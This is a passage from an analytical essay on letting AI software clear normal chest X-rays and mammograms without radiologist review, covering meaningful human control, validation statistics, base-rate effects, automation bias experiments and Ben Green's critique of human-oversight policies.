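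After choosing whose reasons the system should respond to, a hospital still has to decide whether it should respond to what those people have in mind or to what they have good reason to do. Suppose the doctor has not noticed the man's weight loss, so she does not want a closer look even though there is a good reason for one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mostly describe reasons as intentions and plans, which suggests that a system should follow what people want. Guidance control suggests that it should respond to good reasons instead. A drug addict may act on her craving very reliably, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons to stop. By the same logic, the pathway should respond to the weight loss whether or not the doctor has noticed it. If the pathway only had to follow what doctors wanted, it would meet the standard for control more easily when the doctors were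 careless.

This reading makes tracking less useful for determining who is in control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hope to identify a system's controllers by asking whose reasons it follows. But the man's weight loss gives his doctor, the radiologist and the hospital a reason to make sure that someone investigates, so a pathway that responds to it does not single out any of them. Tracking can show whether the pathway responds to the relevant reasons, but a hospital needs the tracing condition to identify a responsible person.

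### Who accepted the operating point?

One way to apply the tracing condition is to ask a hospital to name someone who understands how its software fails and has accepted the operating point. Suppose it names its head of radiology. She accepts that she must answer for missed disease, but she has seen a sensitivity of 99% in a brochure and assumes that the software will miss almost nothing. An engineer at the manufacturer knows exactly which tumours it tends to miss, but he thinks the hospital is responsible for deciding where to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers, who understand the machine, and military commanders, who feel responsible for it, with no one who does both. They conclude that such a system is not under meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it, and that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

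What would the head of radiology have to know? Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a list from Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's ability to obey the law in that particular setting, the need for closer supervision, the means of switching it off and the training of its operators. Adapted to a hospital, the list might look like this:

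- which diseases the software misses, and in which patients
- whether the patients and scanners in its tests resemble the hospital's own
- which patients need a human reader whatever their score
- who can stop the software, and how quickly
- whether the doctors who receive its reports know what "normal" means

Overall sensitivity is not enough for the first item because it counts every missed abnormality equally. The software in the Danish test cleared ten abnormal X-rays, and ten old scars would matter far less than ten tumours.

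Once she knows these things and approves the operating point, the head of radiology is in a similar position to the person who tosses a coin. She cannot tell which patients the software will fail, but she knows roughly how often it will fail and has chosen to rely on it, so she can't later say that the software made the decision. Tracing can therefore work even if she has seen none of the cleared scans. Her name on a form would not be enough, however. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite work suggesting that people who depend on computers for decisions can come to feel less responsible for the results, so training would have to address that as well as the technical facts.

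### Four properties a hospital could check

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. Their examples are automated cars and recruitment software. The last column of this table applies the properties to normal-case exclusion.

| Property | What it requires | Example in a normal-case exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit domain | Designers define where the system can operate and where it morally ought to, and it stays within those limits | The software sees only X-rays of patients without listed warning signs |
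| Compatible understanding | People and software have matching representations of the task and of each other's limits | Doctors know that "normal" means a low score for the image, which is not the same as a healthy chest |
| Ability and authority | Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability | Whoever answers for missed disease can change the operating point or stop the software |
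| Explicit links | Records connect each outcome to human decisions, made by people aware of their responsibility | A log shows the software version and operating point for each cleared scan, and who approved them |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the last property goes further than the original tracing condition, which required only that a suitable person exist. If the smoker turns out to have had a visible tumour, the hospital must also be able to start from his report and find the decisions that led to it. The researchers think that a system that completely lacks even one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four might still fall short.

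The idea of meaningful human control is newer in health care than in weapons or cars. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds that writers on medicine have begun to discuss it in connection with robotic surgery. It is easy to say who controls a surgical robot, because it usually copies the movements of a surgeon who can override it at any time and is responsible for the operation. He adds that software that helps clinicians make decisions, the subject of an ethics primer by Matthias Braun and colleagues, is more common. With normal-case exclusion, where AI clears scans without a radiologist, a hospital cannot simply point to the clinician who used the tool.

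### Could any system fail?

Calvert also says that meaningful human control still gives too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems. A sceptic might go further and say that the conditions are so vague that any hospital could meet them by defining the relevant reasons as those its software already responds to. If the purpose of a chest X-ray is to detect whatever is visible in the image, then image-only software tracks everything relevant, and the smoker's weight loss does not count as a relevant reason.

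The word "relevant" does allow this, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people who accept the tracking condition can disagree about whether a system meets it. But the hospital's definition would be hard to defend. Doctors write symptoms on a referral because they expect them to affect how someone reads the image. Before choosing any software, a hospital could also commit itself to a list of the information its radiologists now use. A pathway in which no one can act on the smoker's symptoms would then clearly fail the tracking condition. The tracing condition is even easier to fail. A hospital fails it if nobody, on its own staff or among the software's designers, both understands what the software misses and accepts responsibility for using it.

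Responsiveness also comes in degrees. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that a system can meet the conditions to a greater or lesser extent. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say the same of their four properties and don't specify how much of each is enough, which they think depends on a close study of the setting. But a hospital has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to let the software clear scans.

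Responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees, but this alone is not a serious objection to the account. Doctors treat blood pressure above a certain level although the risk rises gradually, and guidance control requires only moderate responsiveness. It is harder to compare two pathways when each is better in a different respect. Software might detect small tumours more reliably than a hurried radiologist but be unable to consider a patient's weight loss. The proximity scale does not help with this comparison, since it orders reasons by how closely they influence an action, not by how much they matter. The account can therefore rule out a pathway that ignores an important kind of reason, but it cannot rank the remaining pathways. To rank them, a hospital needs to know how many patients each one harms.

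### When only the organisation understands

A hospital's senior radiologist might know which tumours the software misses, its IT manager might know about every change to the scanners, and its medical director might have accepted responsibility for the whole arrangement. Together they would know everything that tracing requires, but none of them would meet the condition alone. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that a company or a state can have meaningful control over a system, at least for tracking, but tracing still requires a single person who qualifies.

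One person may not need to know so much. Pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and nobody expects them to understand every part of an aircraft. A committee might also choose a better operating point than any of its members would. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat the involvement of many people as a practical difficulty, the "problem of many hands", and look to both organisational processes and technology to address it.

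Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that decisions be traceable to an individual because they want tracing to prevent harm as well as to establish fault afterwards. Suppose the scanners receive an update that makes small tumours fainter. The IT manager records a routine change, the radiologist doesn't hear about it, and the director has no reason to ask. Together, the hospital's staff have all the information they need to stop the software, but no one puts it together.

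The condition requires only that the person be "in the position to understand" the system, so she can rely on what others have checked, as a pilot does. She must receive their reports, know enough to see what they mean for patients, and have the authority to send every scan back to radiologists. A national screening programme could appoint such a person. A small clinic may have no one on staff who qualifies, and the manufacturer's engineers, who understand the software best, may know very little about the clinic's patients.

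## Why calling a scan normal is itself a decision

Before a scan can be called normal, someone has to rule out everything else the image might show. Nash and colleagues write that recognising a normal image with confidence is a critical skill, which some consider harder than spotting disease. Many normal scans are easy, and the usual defence of letting software clear them is that specialists should spend their time on the rest. But whoever answers for the software has to know what it misses, and the disease it misses is in scans that no radiologist opens.

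A normal report also has consequences, because the doctor may stop looking for a problem. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that wrongly calling a patient healthy may do more harm than giving her the wrong diagnosis. A misdiagnosed patient still receives care, and her doctor may notice that her other symptoms don't fit the diagnosis.

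### The circularity objection

The objection to leaving the cleared scans unread runs as follows:

1. Radiologists check a diagnostic system to catch its errors.
2. The system can err by flagging a healthy scan or by reporting a diseased scan as normal.
3. If it flags a healthy scan, a radiologist reads the scan and can put the mistake right. If it reports a diseased scan as normal, the patient may go untreated, so this is the dangerous error.
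4. Every diseased scan that the system reports as normal is, by definition, among the scans it clears.
5. Normal-case exclusion keeps the cleared scans from radiologists.
6. Radiologists therefore check the system everywhere except where the dangerous error can occur, and the only reason not to check there is that the system found nothing.

An AI that clears normal scans determines which scans radiologists see, and therefore which of its own decisions they can check. Nash and colleagues come close to this objection when they discuss monitoring. Hospitals normally learn about reporting errors from discrepancy audits, which compare radiologists' reports with other readings of the same scans. Once radiologists stop reading the cleared scans, the audits have nothing to compare for those scans. Nash and colleagues also doubt that incident reports would fill the gap, since staff seldom report faults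 in medical devices.

### What a tested score adds

Supporters can deny the sixth step, because the software clears only scans with very low scores, and in the 2023 Danish test it left most normal scans to radiologists. *AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that also estimates how well each X-ray fits the data it was trained on. The system then either issues a decision or passes the X-ray to a person with a suggested label.

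Validation breaks the circle in a way that a score alone would not, because the software produces the score too. In a good validation study, radiologists read every scan without seeing the software's output, including the scans it would have cleared, and the researchers count the cases of disease the software missed. This gives a hospital a reason, independent of the software, to trust a low score. So the objection fails against a hospital that relies on such a count, but it still applies later, when the hospital keeps relying on an old count that nobody adds to.

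Validation can establish how often cleared scans are abnormal, but not which ones are. Its results apply only to the software version and operating point tested, and to patients like those in the study. They also depend on which abnormalities the software is designed to detect. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues tested a Lunit product that scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100 (*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, 2024). They defined an X-ray's "normality" as 100 minus the highest score, so a disease outside the list might not lower this number at all. Even at a cautious setting, the software cleared an X-ray with a mass at the root of the left lung, which all three radiologists had called urgent and a CT scan confirmed. The researchers suspect that the software checked for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. Lunit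 had not designed the product to identify normal X-rays.

The error count also depends on who supplies the right answers. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British comparison of ChestLink with 82,761 existing clinical reports, which a language program had sorted into normal and abnormal. ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays as normal. The clinicians disagreed on 426 of these (4.3%), and 15 of the disagreements were clinically significant. But if the clinician and ChestLink had both missed a tumour, the comparison would have counted that as agreement.

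Test results for one version of the software also don't automatically apply to the next. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, found that the software they tested had cleared an X-ray with a lung nodule that later proved to be cancer. A newer version flagged the X-ray, but the old figures do not show whether that version misses something else.

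### No findings, or none that matter

Counting missed abnormalities requires a definition of an abnormality, and the chest X-ray studies define it differently. In 2023 the Danish researchers required a normal X-ray to show nothing at all, not even age-related wear or a harmless extra rib. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, relaxed this by allowing a list of findings they considered unremarkable. Mansoor, Schmuecking and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI to Identify Chest Radiographs with No Actionable Disease*, which Siemens Healthineers funded, went through the chest part by part and listed what would require action. They included moderate curvature of the spine, for example, but not surgical clips.

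| Study | What counts as normal | Patients | Share normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues (2023) | No abnormality of any kind | Danish hospitals | 28% |
| Schalekamp and colleagues | No abnormality; even a medical device is a finding | Dutch hospitals | 29% |
| Plesner and colleagues (2024) | Nothing beyond a list of unremarkable findings | Danish hospitals | 37% |
| Mansoor and colleagues | No disease that requires action | American outpatients | 71% |
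| Kumar and colleagues | Nothing that requires more imaging or follow-up | English outpatients and family doctors' patients | 88% |

Some of this spread comes from the patients, since people in hospital are sicker. The Dutch study shows the effect of the definition alone more clearly, because its radiologists graded every finding. At its cautious setting, the software cleared 314 of 1,670 X-rays, and 60 of those 314 were abnormal. Of the 60, 45 had clinically unimportant findings, such as a calcified aorta, 11 had findings that were relevant but not urgent, and four had urgent ones. So the software wrongly cleared about one in five of the 314 if every finding counts, one in 21 if only relevant findings count, and one in 79 if only urgent ones do.

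The radiologists did not fully agree on urgency either. All three considered the mass urgent, but each of the other missed X-rays was considered urgent by only two. One of those X-rays showed a lymph node that earlier CT scans had found to be stable. Standards also vary between studies. The Dutch researchers classed old rib fractures as clinically relevant, while Kumar and colleagues mention them as something a radiologist might not need to report. Nash and colleagues add that "normal" may mean something different for a young patient than for an old one with chronic lung disease. They want "normal" to be defined by professional consensus or a regulator, and they want manufacturers to disclose the definition they used.

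Asking only for "findings that matter" is sensible, since few patients benefit from hearing about a harmless extra rib. But deciding which findings matter is a medical judgment about what a doctor can safely ignore. The software then applies that judgment to thousands of people whose own doctors did not make that decision.

### One cleared X-ray in thirteen

In the 2023 Danish test, the software (ChestLink, according to AuntMinnie) caught 99.1% of the X-rays that three chest radiologists had labelled abnormal. The hospitals' own radiology reports had identified 72.3% of them. For critical abnormalities, the software caught 99.8% and the reports 93.5%.

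The gap of 27 percentage points exaggerates the software's advantage, because radiologists leave trivial findings out of their reports. When Plesner and colleagues stopped counting unremarkable findings in 2024, the reports' sensitivity was 87.2%, although the sample had also changed. Critical findings allow a fairer comparison, which still favours the software. It missed one of 617 critical X-rays, while the reports missed 39 of 597. But with only one miss, the software's true miss rate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 99.1% to 99.9%, so it could miss nearly one critical X-ray in a hundred.

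A patient who has just received a normal report wants to know something else, namely how likely the report is to be wrong. The full results answer this:

| | AI clears | Goes to radiologists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 10 | 1,090 | 1,100 |
| Normal | 120 | 309 | 429 |
| Total | 130 | 1,399 | 1,529 |

Ten of the 130 cleared X-rays, or one in 13, were abnormal. Nine had minor findings, and RSNA's examples include an extra rib and small bone spurs on the spine. The tenth was from a 44-year-old man with chest pain and shortness of breath. He had pneumonia, which a CT scan revealed five hours later. It was so faint on the X-ray that the hospital's radiologist had also called the X-ray normal.

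How can software that catches 99.1% of abnormal X-rays be wrong in one normal report out of 13? Most of the patients were ill. There were 1,100 abnormal X-rays from which a few could slip through, and only 429 normal ones, most of which the software declined to clear. If *p* is the share of people scanned whose X-rays are abnormal, the chance that a cleared X-ray is abnormal is

*p* × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

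The Danish sensitivity and specificity, applied to 10,000 people at a time, give these results:

| Share of X-rays that are abnormal | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Normal X-rays cleared | Cleared X-rays that are abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72%, as in the Danish test | 65 | 785 | 1 in 13 |
| 10% | 9 | 2,517 | about 1 in 280 |
| 1% | 1 | 2,769 | about 1 in 3,000 |

The software and its operating point are the same in every row, and only the people scanned differ. The lower rows are realistic for preventive check-ups. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays in that setting show disease. A hospital that buys software because of its results in check-ups may therefore get normal reports that are much riskier than it would expect from the brochure.

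The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but in practice they change too. Vasilev and colleagues pooled 11 studies and found that differences in sensitivity were explained by whether the patients came from hospitals or the general population. They estimated sensitivity at 99.9% and specificity at 100% in the general population, against 96.2% and 70% in hospitals. They conclude that the technology is ready for use, but only three of the studies covered the general population, one of those three was their own, and they rated five of the 11 as having a high risk of bias. Disease may also be fainter and easier to miss in people who feel well.

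### A reassuring figure for poor software

Kumar and colleagues tested software from the company Qure.ai, which employed most of the researchers, on 522 X-rays from patients of family doctors and outpatient clinics in an English NHS trust. It cleared 348, of which two were abnormal, or one in 174. That is a much lower rate than one in 13, but the software had fewer abnormal X-rays to miss. It caught 62 of 64, or 96.9%, which made it less sensitive than the software in Denmark. One of its two misses was the cancer. The other patient's follow-up CT scan was normal.

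Using the same kind of calculation as above, Kumar and colleagues estimate that 11% of the software's normal reports would have been wrong if only a quarter of the X-rays had been normal, and under 0.5% if nine-tenths had been.

When a disease is rare enough, nearly all normal reports will be correct even if the software is bad at finding it. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, cites an emergency department where four of 346 chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The AI found three of the four, and 99.7% of its negative results were correct. A program that called every X-ray negative would have been right 98.8% of the time.

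Researchers can also make the same misses look larger or smaller by dividing them by different totals. In the American outpatient study, software cleared 47 X-rays with disease that required action and correctly cleared 2,891 others. In their summary, Mansoor and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.3%, which is the share of everyone scanned. The 47 are also 1.1% of the patients with such disease and 1.6% of all patients the software cleared. For a patient holding a normal report, the relevant figure is the 1.6%, or about one in 63. None of the misses was critical, but nine had significant findings, such as a bulging aorta.

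Averages can also hide differences between groups of patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained research models on three large public collections of chest X-rays and measured how often the models labelled sick people as having no finding. In the collection with the most information about patients, this error was more common for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those on Medicaid, the American insurance for people on low incomes. The reference labels came from clinical records, so they may reflect doctors' past failures to diagnose these groups. These models were not certified products, but the problem persists with newer methods. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of around 20% in such errors between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

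Even when software misses a larger share of sick patients among the young than among the old, a young patient's normal report may be more reliable, because fewer young people are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this reversal. A hospital that compared only the reliability of normal reports could wrongly conclude that its software served young people best.

### Where to set the threshold

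Plesner and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with X-rays from 1,961 patients, of which 1,231 were "remarkable", meaning they showed something that mattered. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* names the software as Annalise's Enterprise CXR, which looks for 124 findings, 39 of them unremarkable. The researchers adapted it, outside its approved use, to give each X-ray a single score, and tried three operating points. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their percentages.

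| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared | Cleared X-rays that are remarkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | about 1 | about 1 in 180 |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | about 12 | about 1 in 30 |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | about 25 | about 1 in 16 |

Lowering the software's sensitivity from 99% to 98% would gain the hospital very little. It would clear 41 more unremarkable X-rays, but also about 12 more remarkable ones. One of the remarkable X-rays belonged to a 67-year-old woman whose tumour looked like a harmless thickening of the lining of the lung. Her radiologist had noted the thickening and sent her for a CT scan. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), the software flagged her X-ray at the two stricter settings but cleared it at 98%.

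The researchers also asked whether the software's mistakes were worse than people's. They set it to miss 158 remarkable X-rays, the same number the radiology reports had missed, and had a radiologist grade the misses without knowing which came from the software. A miss was critical if he would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked that someone had already acted, or insisted on follow-up imaging. The software had 27 critical misses and the reports had 14. Plesner thinks radiologists avoid some serious errors because they know why the patient came.

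The software therefore had to be more sensitive than the radiologists, who caught 87.2% of remarkable X-rays. To do no more serious harm than the existing reports, it had to catch at least 95.4%. All three settings in the table are well above that threshold, a strong result for exclusion. But the result comes from old X-rays, and Plesner wants a trial in a working hospital before wide use.

### Gefter against Jha

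At the Radiological Society of North America's annual meeting in December 2025, two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated whether AI should report chest X-rays on its own. Saurabh Jha argued that it should. According to Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, he said of the chest X-ray, "It's a data point," and compared it to a white blood cell count, which no pathologist checks by hand. His reason, Klenske reports in the society's *Daily Bulletin*, was that hospitals no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis but to confirm that a procedure, such as placing a feeding tube, has worked.

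Warren Gefter called total autonomy a "pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. In his view, AI cannot yet reason about what a finding means for a particular patient, and no method can reliably detect changes in its performance after deployment (drift) as they happen. He also gave examples of absurd errors, such as reporting an artificial hip on a chest X-ray. He would rather have AI draft reports for radiologists.

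In an informal poll reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter. They may still support normal-case exclusion, because the debate covered all chest X-rays, including those with complicated disease. Gefter said that AI is good at identifying X-rays that are normal or show no actionable disease, and he helped write the American outpatient study. The invented hip is an error of generative AI, which composes its own text. Software that only issues a standard normal report cannot make that error, though it can miss a tumour.

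The two men differ mainly over how much depends on the report. A nurse who has placed a tube may need an X-ray only to find where its tip is, and the staff go on watching the patient. Jha's proposed report for portable X-rays fits this use. It would cover the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs hold more or less air than before, and whether a lung has collapsed. A blood count is similar because the machine supplies a number and a doctor decides what it means, whereas "normal" is already an interpretation of the image.

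Jha's argument is weakest where excluding normal X-rays would save the most work. Schalekamp and colleagues left bedside X-rays out of their test because few are normal and doctors use them to monitor patients, not to rule out disease. Most normal X-rays come from outpatients and people at check-ups, and doctors do use those images to look for disease, as the missed cancer in England shows. A normal report is least often wrong for these people. But when it is wrong for a driver at a routine check-up, no doctor is investigating a symptom, so it may be a long time before anyone has a reason to look again.

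## What makes a human check effective

A hospital could restore case-level oversight by asking a radiologist to confirm every scan the software clears, but her approval controls the decision only if she can notice the software's mistake and would act on it. The missile operators in Cummings's experiment also had to approve each decision, and they were less accurate when the computer was wrong.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turn this idea into four conditions. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they use "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. A person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has all of these:

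1. **Causal power.** She can change what the system does, or at least what happens as a result.
2. **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would avert it.
3. **Self-control.** She can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out, which includes keeping her mind on the task.
4. **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their proper weight.

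Anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for how she does the job. Sterz and colleagues add the fourth because a responsible person can still do it badly. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software might have the power, knowledge and self-control to correct it, but use them to lower the ranking of applicants the software had ranked fairly. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

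### Three hundred normal mammograms a day

Suppose a radiologist had to confirm the software's normal reports at a rate of 300 mammograms a day. In the invented screening programme, one of the 5,971 mammograms the software cleared showed a cancer, so she would come across a cancer about once in 20 working days.

A radiologist has causal power if she can hold back a report before the patient receives it. If she signs only after everyone has acted on the report, as may happen in Lithuania, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that isn't connected to anything. Having no real choice may also affect how people see their role. In an experiment with a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

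The radiologist probably means well, but her duty to catch the software's mistakes can conflict with her department's need for her to get through the list. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation, she may accept the software's reading of a doubtful mammogram. Accountability may make people more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues think it can also have this effect, since someone who has to file a report each time she overrules the system may stop overruling it.

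The other two conditions are harder for her to meet. Self-control is difficult when there is almost nothing to find, and her knowledge of the case changes once she has seen the software's answer.

### Rare cancers are easier to miss

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in the original experiment missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

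In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the same effect in radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary worklist of 14 breast specialists at an American hospital. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of the scans on the worklist. The specialists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed on the worklist, seven were found by all six readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

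The tumours were therefore visible, but rarity may not be the only reason the specialists missed them. In the second session they knew they were in a study, and people may look harder when they know they are being tested. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation ought to be higher when the patients seem real. They could not separate the effect of rarity from the effect of being tested, because staff in a working clinic would notice a large increase in cancers.

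People who rarely find anything tend to want stronger evidence before they report something, and they stop searching sooner. Their attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Mind wandering is a problem of self-control in Sterz's sense, and telling a conscientious radiologist to concentrate may not solve it.

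Normal-case exclusion changes how rare cancer is in the scans that people read. In the invented programme, 0.5% of all mammograms show cancer, compared with 1.2% of those that go to radiologists. The higher rate is probably only a small advantage, since Evans and colleagues thought that their own increase from 0.3% to about 1% was unlikely to change how radiologists read. For someone who only confirms normal reports, just 0.017% of the scans show cancer. If rarity makes people miss cancers, this person would be especially likely to miss them.

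### When the software marks nothing

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions, can make it harder for a human checker to recognize when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

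That experiment used no real AI, and a wrong rating is not always a missed cancer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a false normal report. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The software missed the cancer in 14 cases. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the software and 39% with it.

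The readers coped much better when the software marked healthy tissue, correctly passing 39% of the healthy women, up from 21% without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wanted to recall without AI, but only two wanted to recall after the software had put three marks on it. An experienced reader can look at a mark and decide that it's harmless, but a normal report has no marks, so it gives her nothing in particular to reconsider.

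Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), helps to explain this. According to RSNA, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and AI support made the radiologists more accurate overall. HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* reports that with AI support they looked at 9.5% of the breast's area, down from 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on the tumours, up from 4.4. This narrower search helps when the software points to the right place, but it also means that radiologists look less at the areas where a cancer the software missed would be.

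Results for chest X-rays are less consistent. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* tested three radiologists with and without boxes that AI had drawn around abnormalities. On X-rays where the AI had missed something, one radiologist's accuracy was 16.7% with the boxes and 66.7% without them. The other two did slightly better with the boxes. Three radiologists are too few to establish an average effect, but a hospital should not assume that all its radiologists react to the software in the same way.

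Bad advice from a person can do similar damage. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave people advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made them less accurate whichever label it carried. In double reading, people may trust a colleague too much. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. The readers still did worse overall with AI, reaching the correct decision in 80.8% of cases compared with 85.0% with two people, because the AI raised more false alarms.

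### From the laboratory to the clinic

None of these percentages measures how often a radiologist in a working clinic will confirm a false normal report. Researchers have to fill their tests with cancers and wrong suggestions because they would otherwise need many thousands of scans to observe a single failure. The software missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 British test cases, whereas in the invented programme it misses a cancer once in 10,000 mammograms. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the British study used one company's product and that its readers had little experience working with AI.

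It is hard to know whether this makes the results overstate or understate automation bias. Readers who use a product for years may learn where it fails. But if it is almost always right, they have good reason to stop checking it carefully, and Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems. A long run without visible mistakes can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The participants in these experiments had not experienced such a run, so the effect could be stronger in a clinic, even though each reader would see far fewer cases in which the AI was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

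The experiments give good reason to think that a wrong normal result makes a cancer harder to find, even for specialists, but a hospital can't use them to predict how much harder it will be for its own staff.

### Ben Green's argument

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some require officials to keep the discretion to overrule it, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. By human oversight Green means case-level oversight, and his argument against relying on it goes roughly like this:

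1. Algorithms make mistakes in serious decisions, so people need protection from those mistakes.
2. Oversight rules make a human reviewer the protection. They assume that she can tell good outputs from bad ones and correct the bad ones.
3. The evidence indicates that people often can't. They accept wrong outputs and overrule right ones.
4. The rules therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
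5. Because the rules look like protection, governments adopt flawed algorithms that they would otherwise have to improve or reject, and the blame for mistakes shifts to the reviewer.
6. Governments should therefore stop relying on such rules. Before using an algorithm, they should have to show publicly that it suits the decision and that any human review of it works.

For the third step, Green cites London police who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overruling algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and doing so more harshly when the defendant was Black. A deeper difficulty, according to Green, is that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to pick out its bad predictions, which is harder than making a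 prediction themselves.

This step is the most open to challenge in radiology. A judge can't see whether a defendant will commit another crime, but a radiologist may be able to see a tumour that software has missed. The British readers found most of the missed cancers when they worked alone. In breast imaging, a recent experiment found that heatmaps did help people spot an algorithm's errors, so Green's claim that explanations don't help also looks too strong there. Still, the drop from 71% to 39% is the kind of failure he describes.

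The fifth step is about politics, and Green supports it with cases. In one, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld a man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any decision, and that a court that distrusted the score should have kept it out of sentencing. One case can't show how often governments reason like this. But the NHS's promise that a specialist will see every scan in its trial offers the same kind of reassurance, and the value of that promise depends on how well the specialist reads scans after seeing the AI's result.

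### Remove the check or refuse the software?

Two people could accept Green's first four steps and still disagree about what a hospital should do. A hospital manager might say that if the radiologist's signature protects nobody, the hospital should save her time and let the software report alone. A patient might say that she accepted the software only because a radiologist signed off, so the hospital should stop using the software.

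The manager also assumes that the software is good enough without a check, and the patient assumes that it isn't. Evidence that people are poor checkers supports neither assumption, because it doesn't show how well the software performs.

Green rejects both conclusions as general rules. He would decide case by case, based on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests for accuracy and fairness, he accepts mainly or wholly automated decisions, and warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. If the decision needs discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he thinks people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, and an algorithm may assist them only if research shows that it helps.

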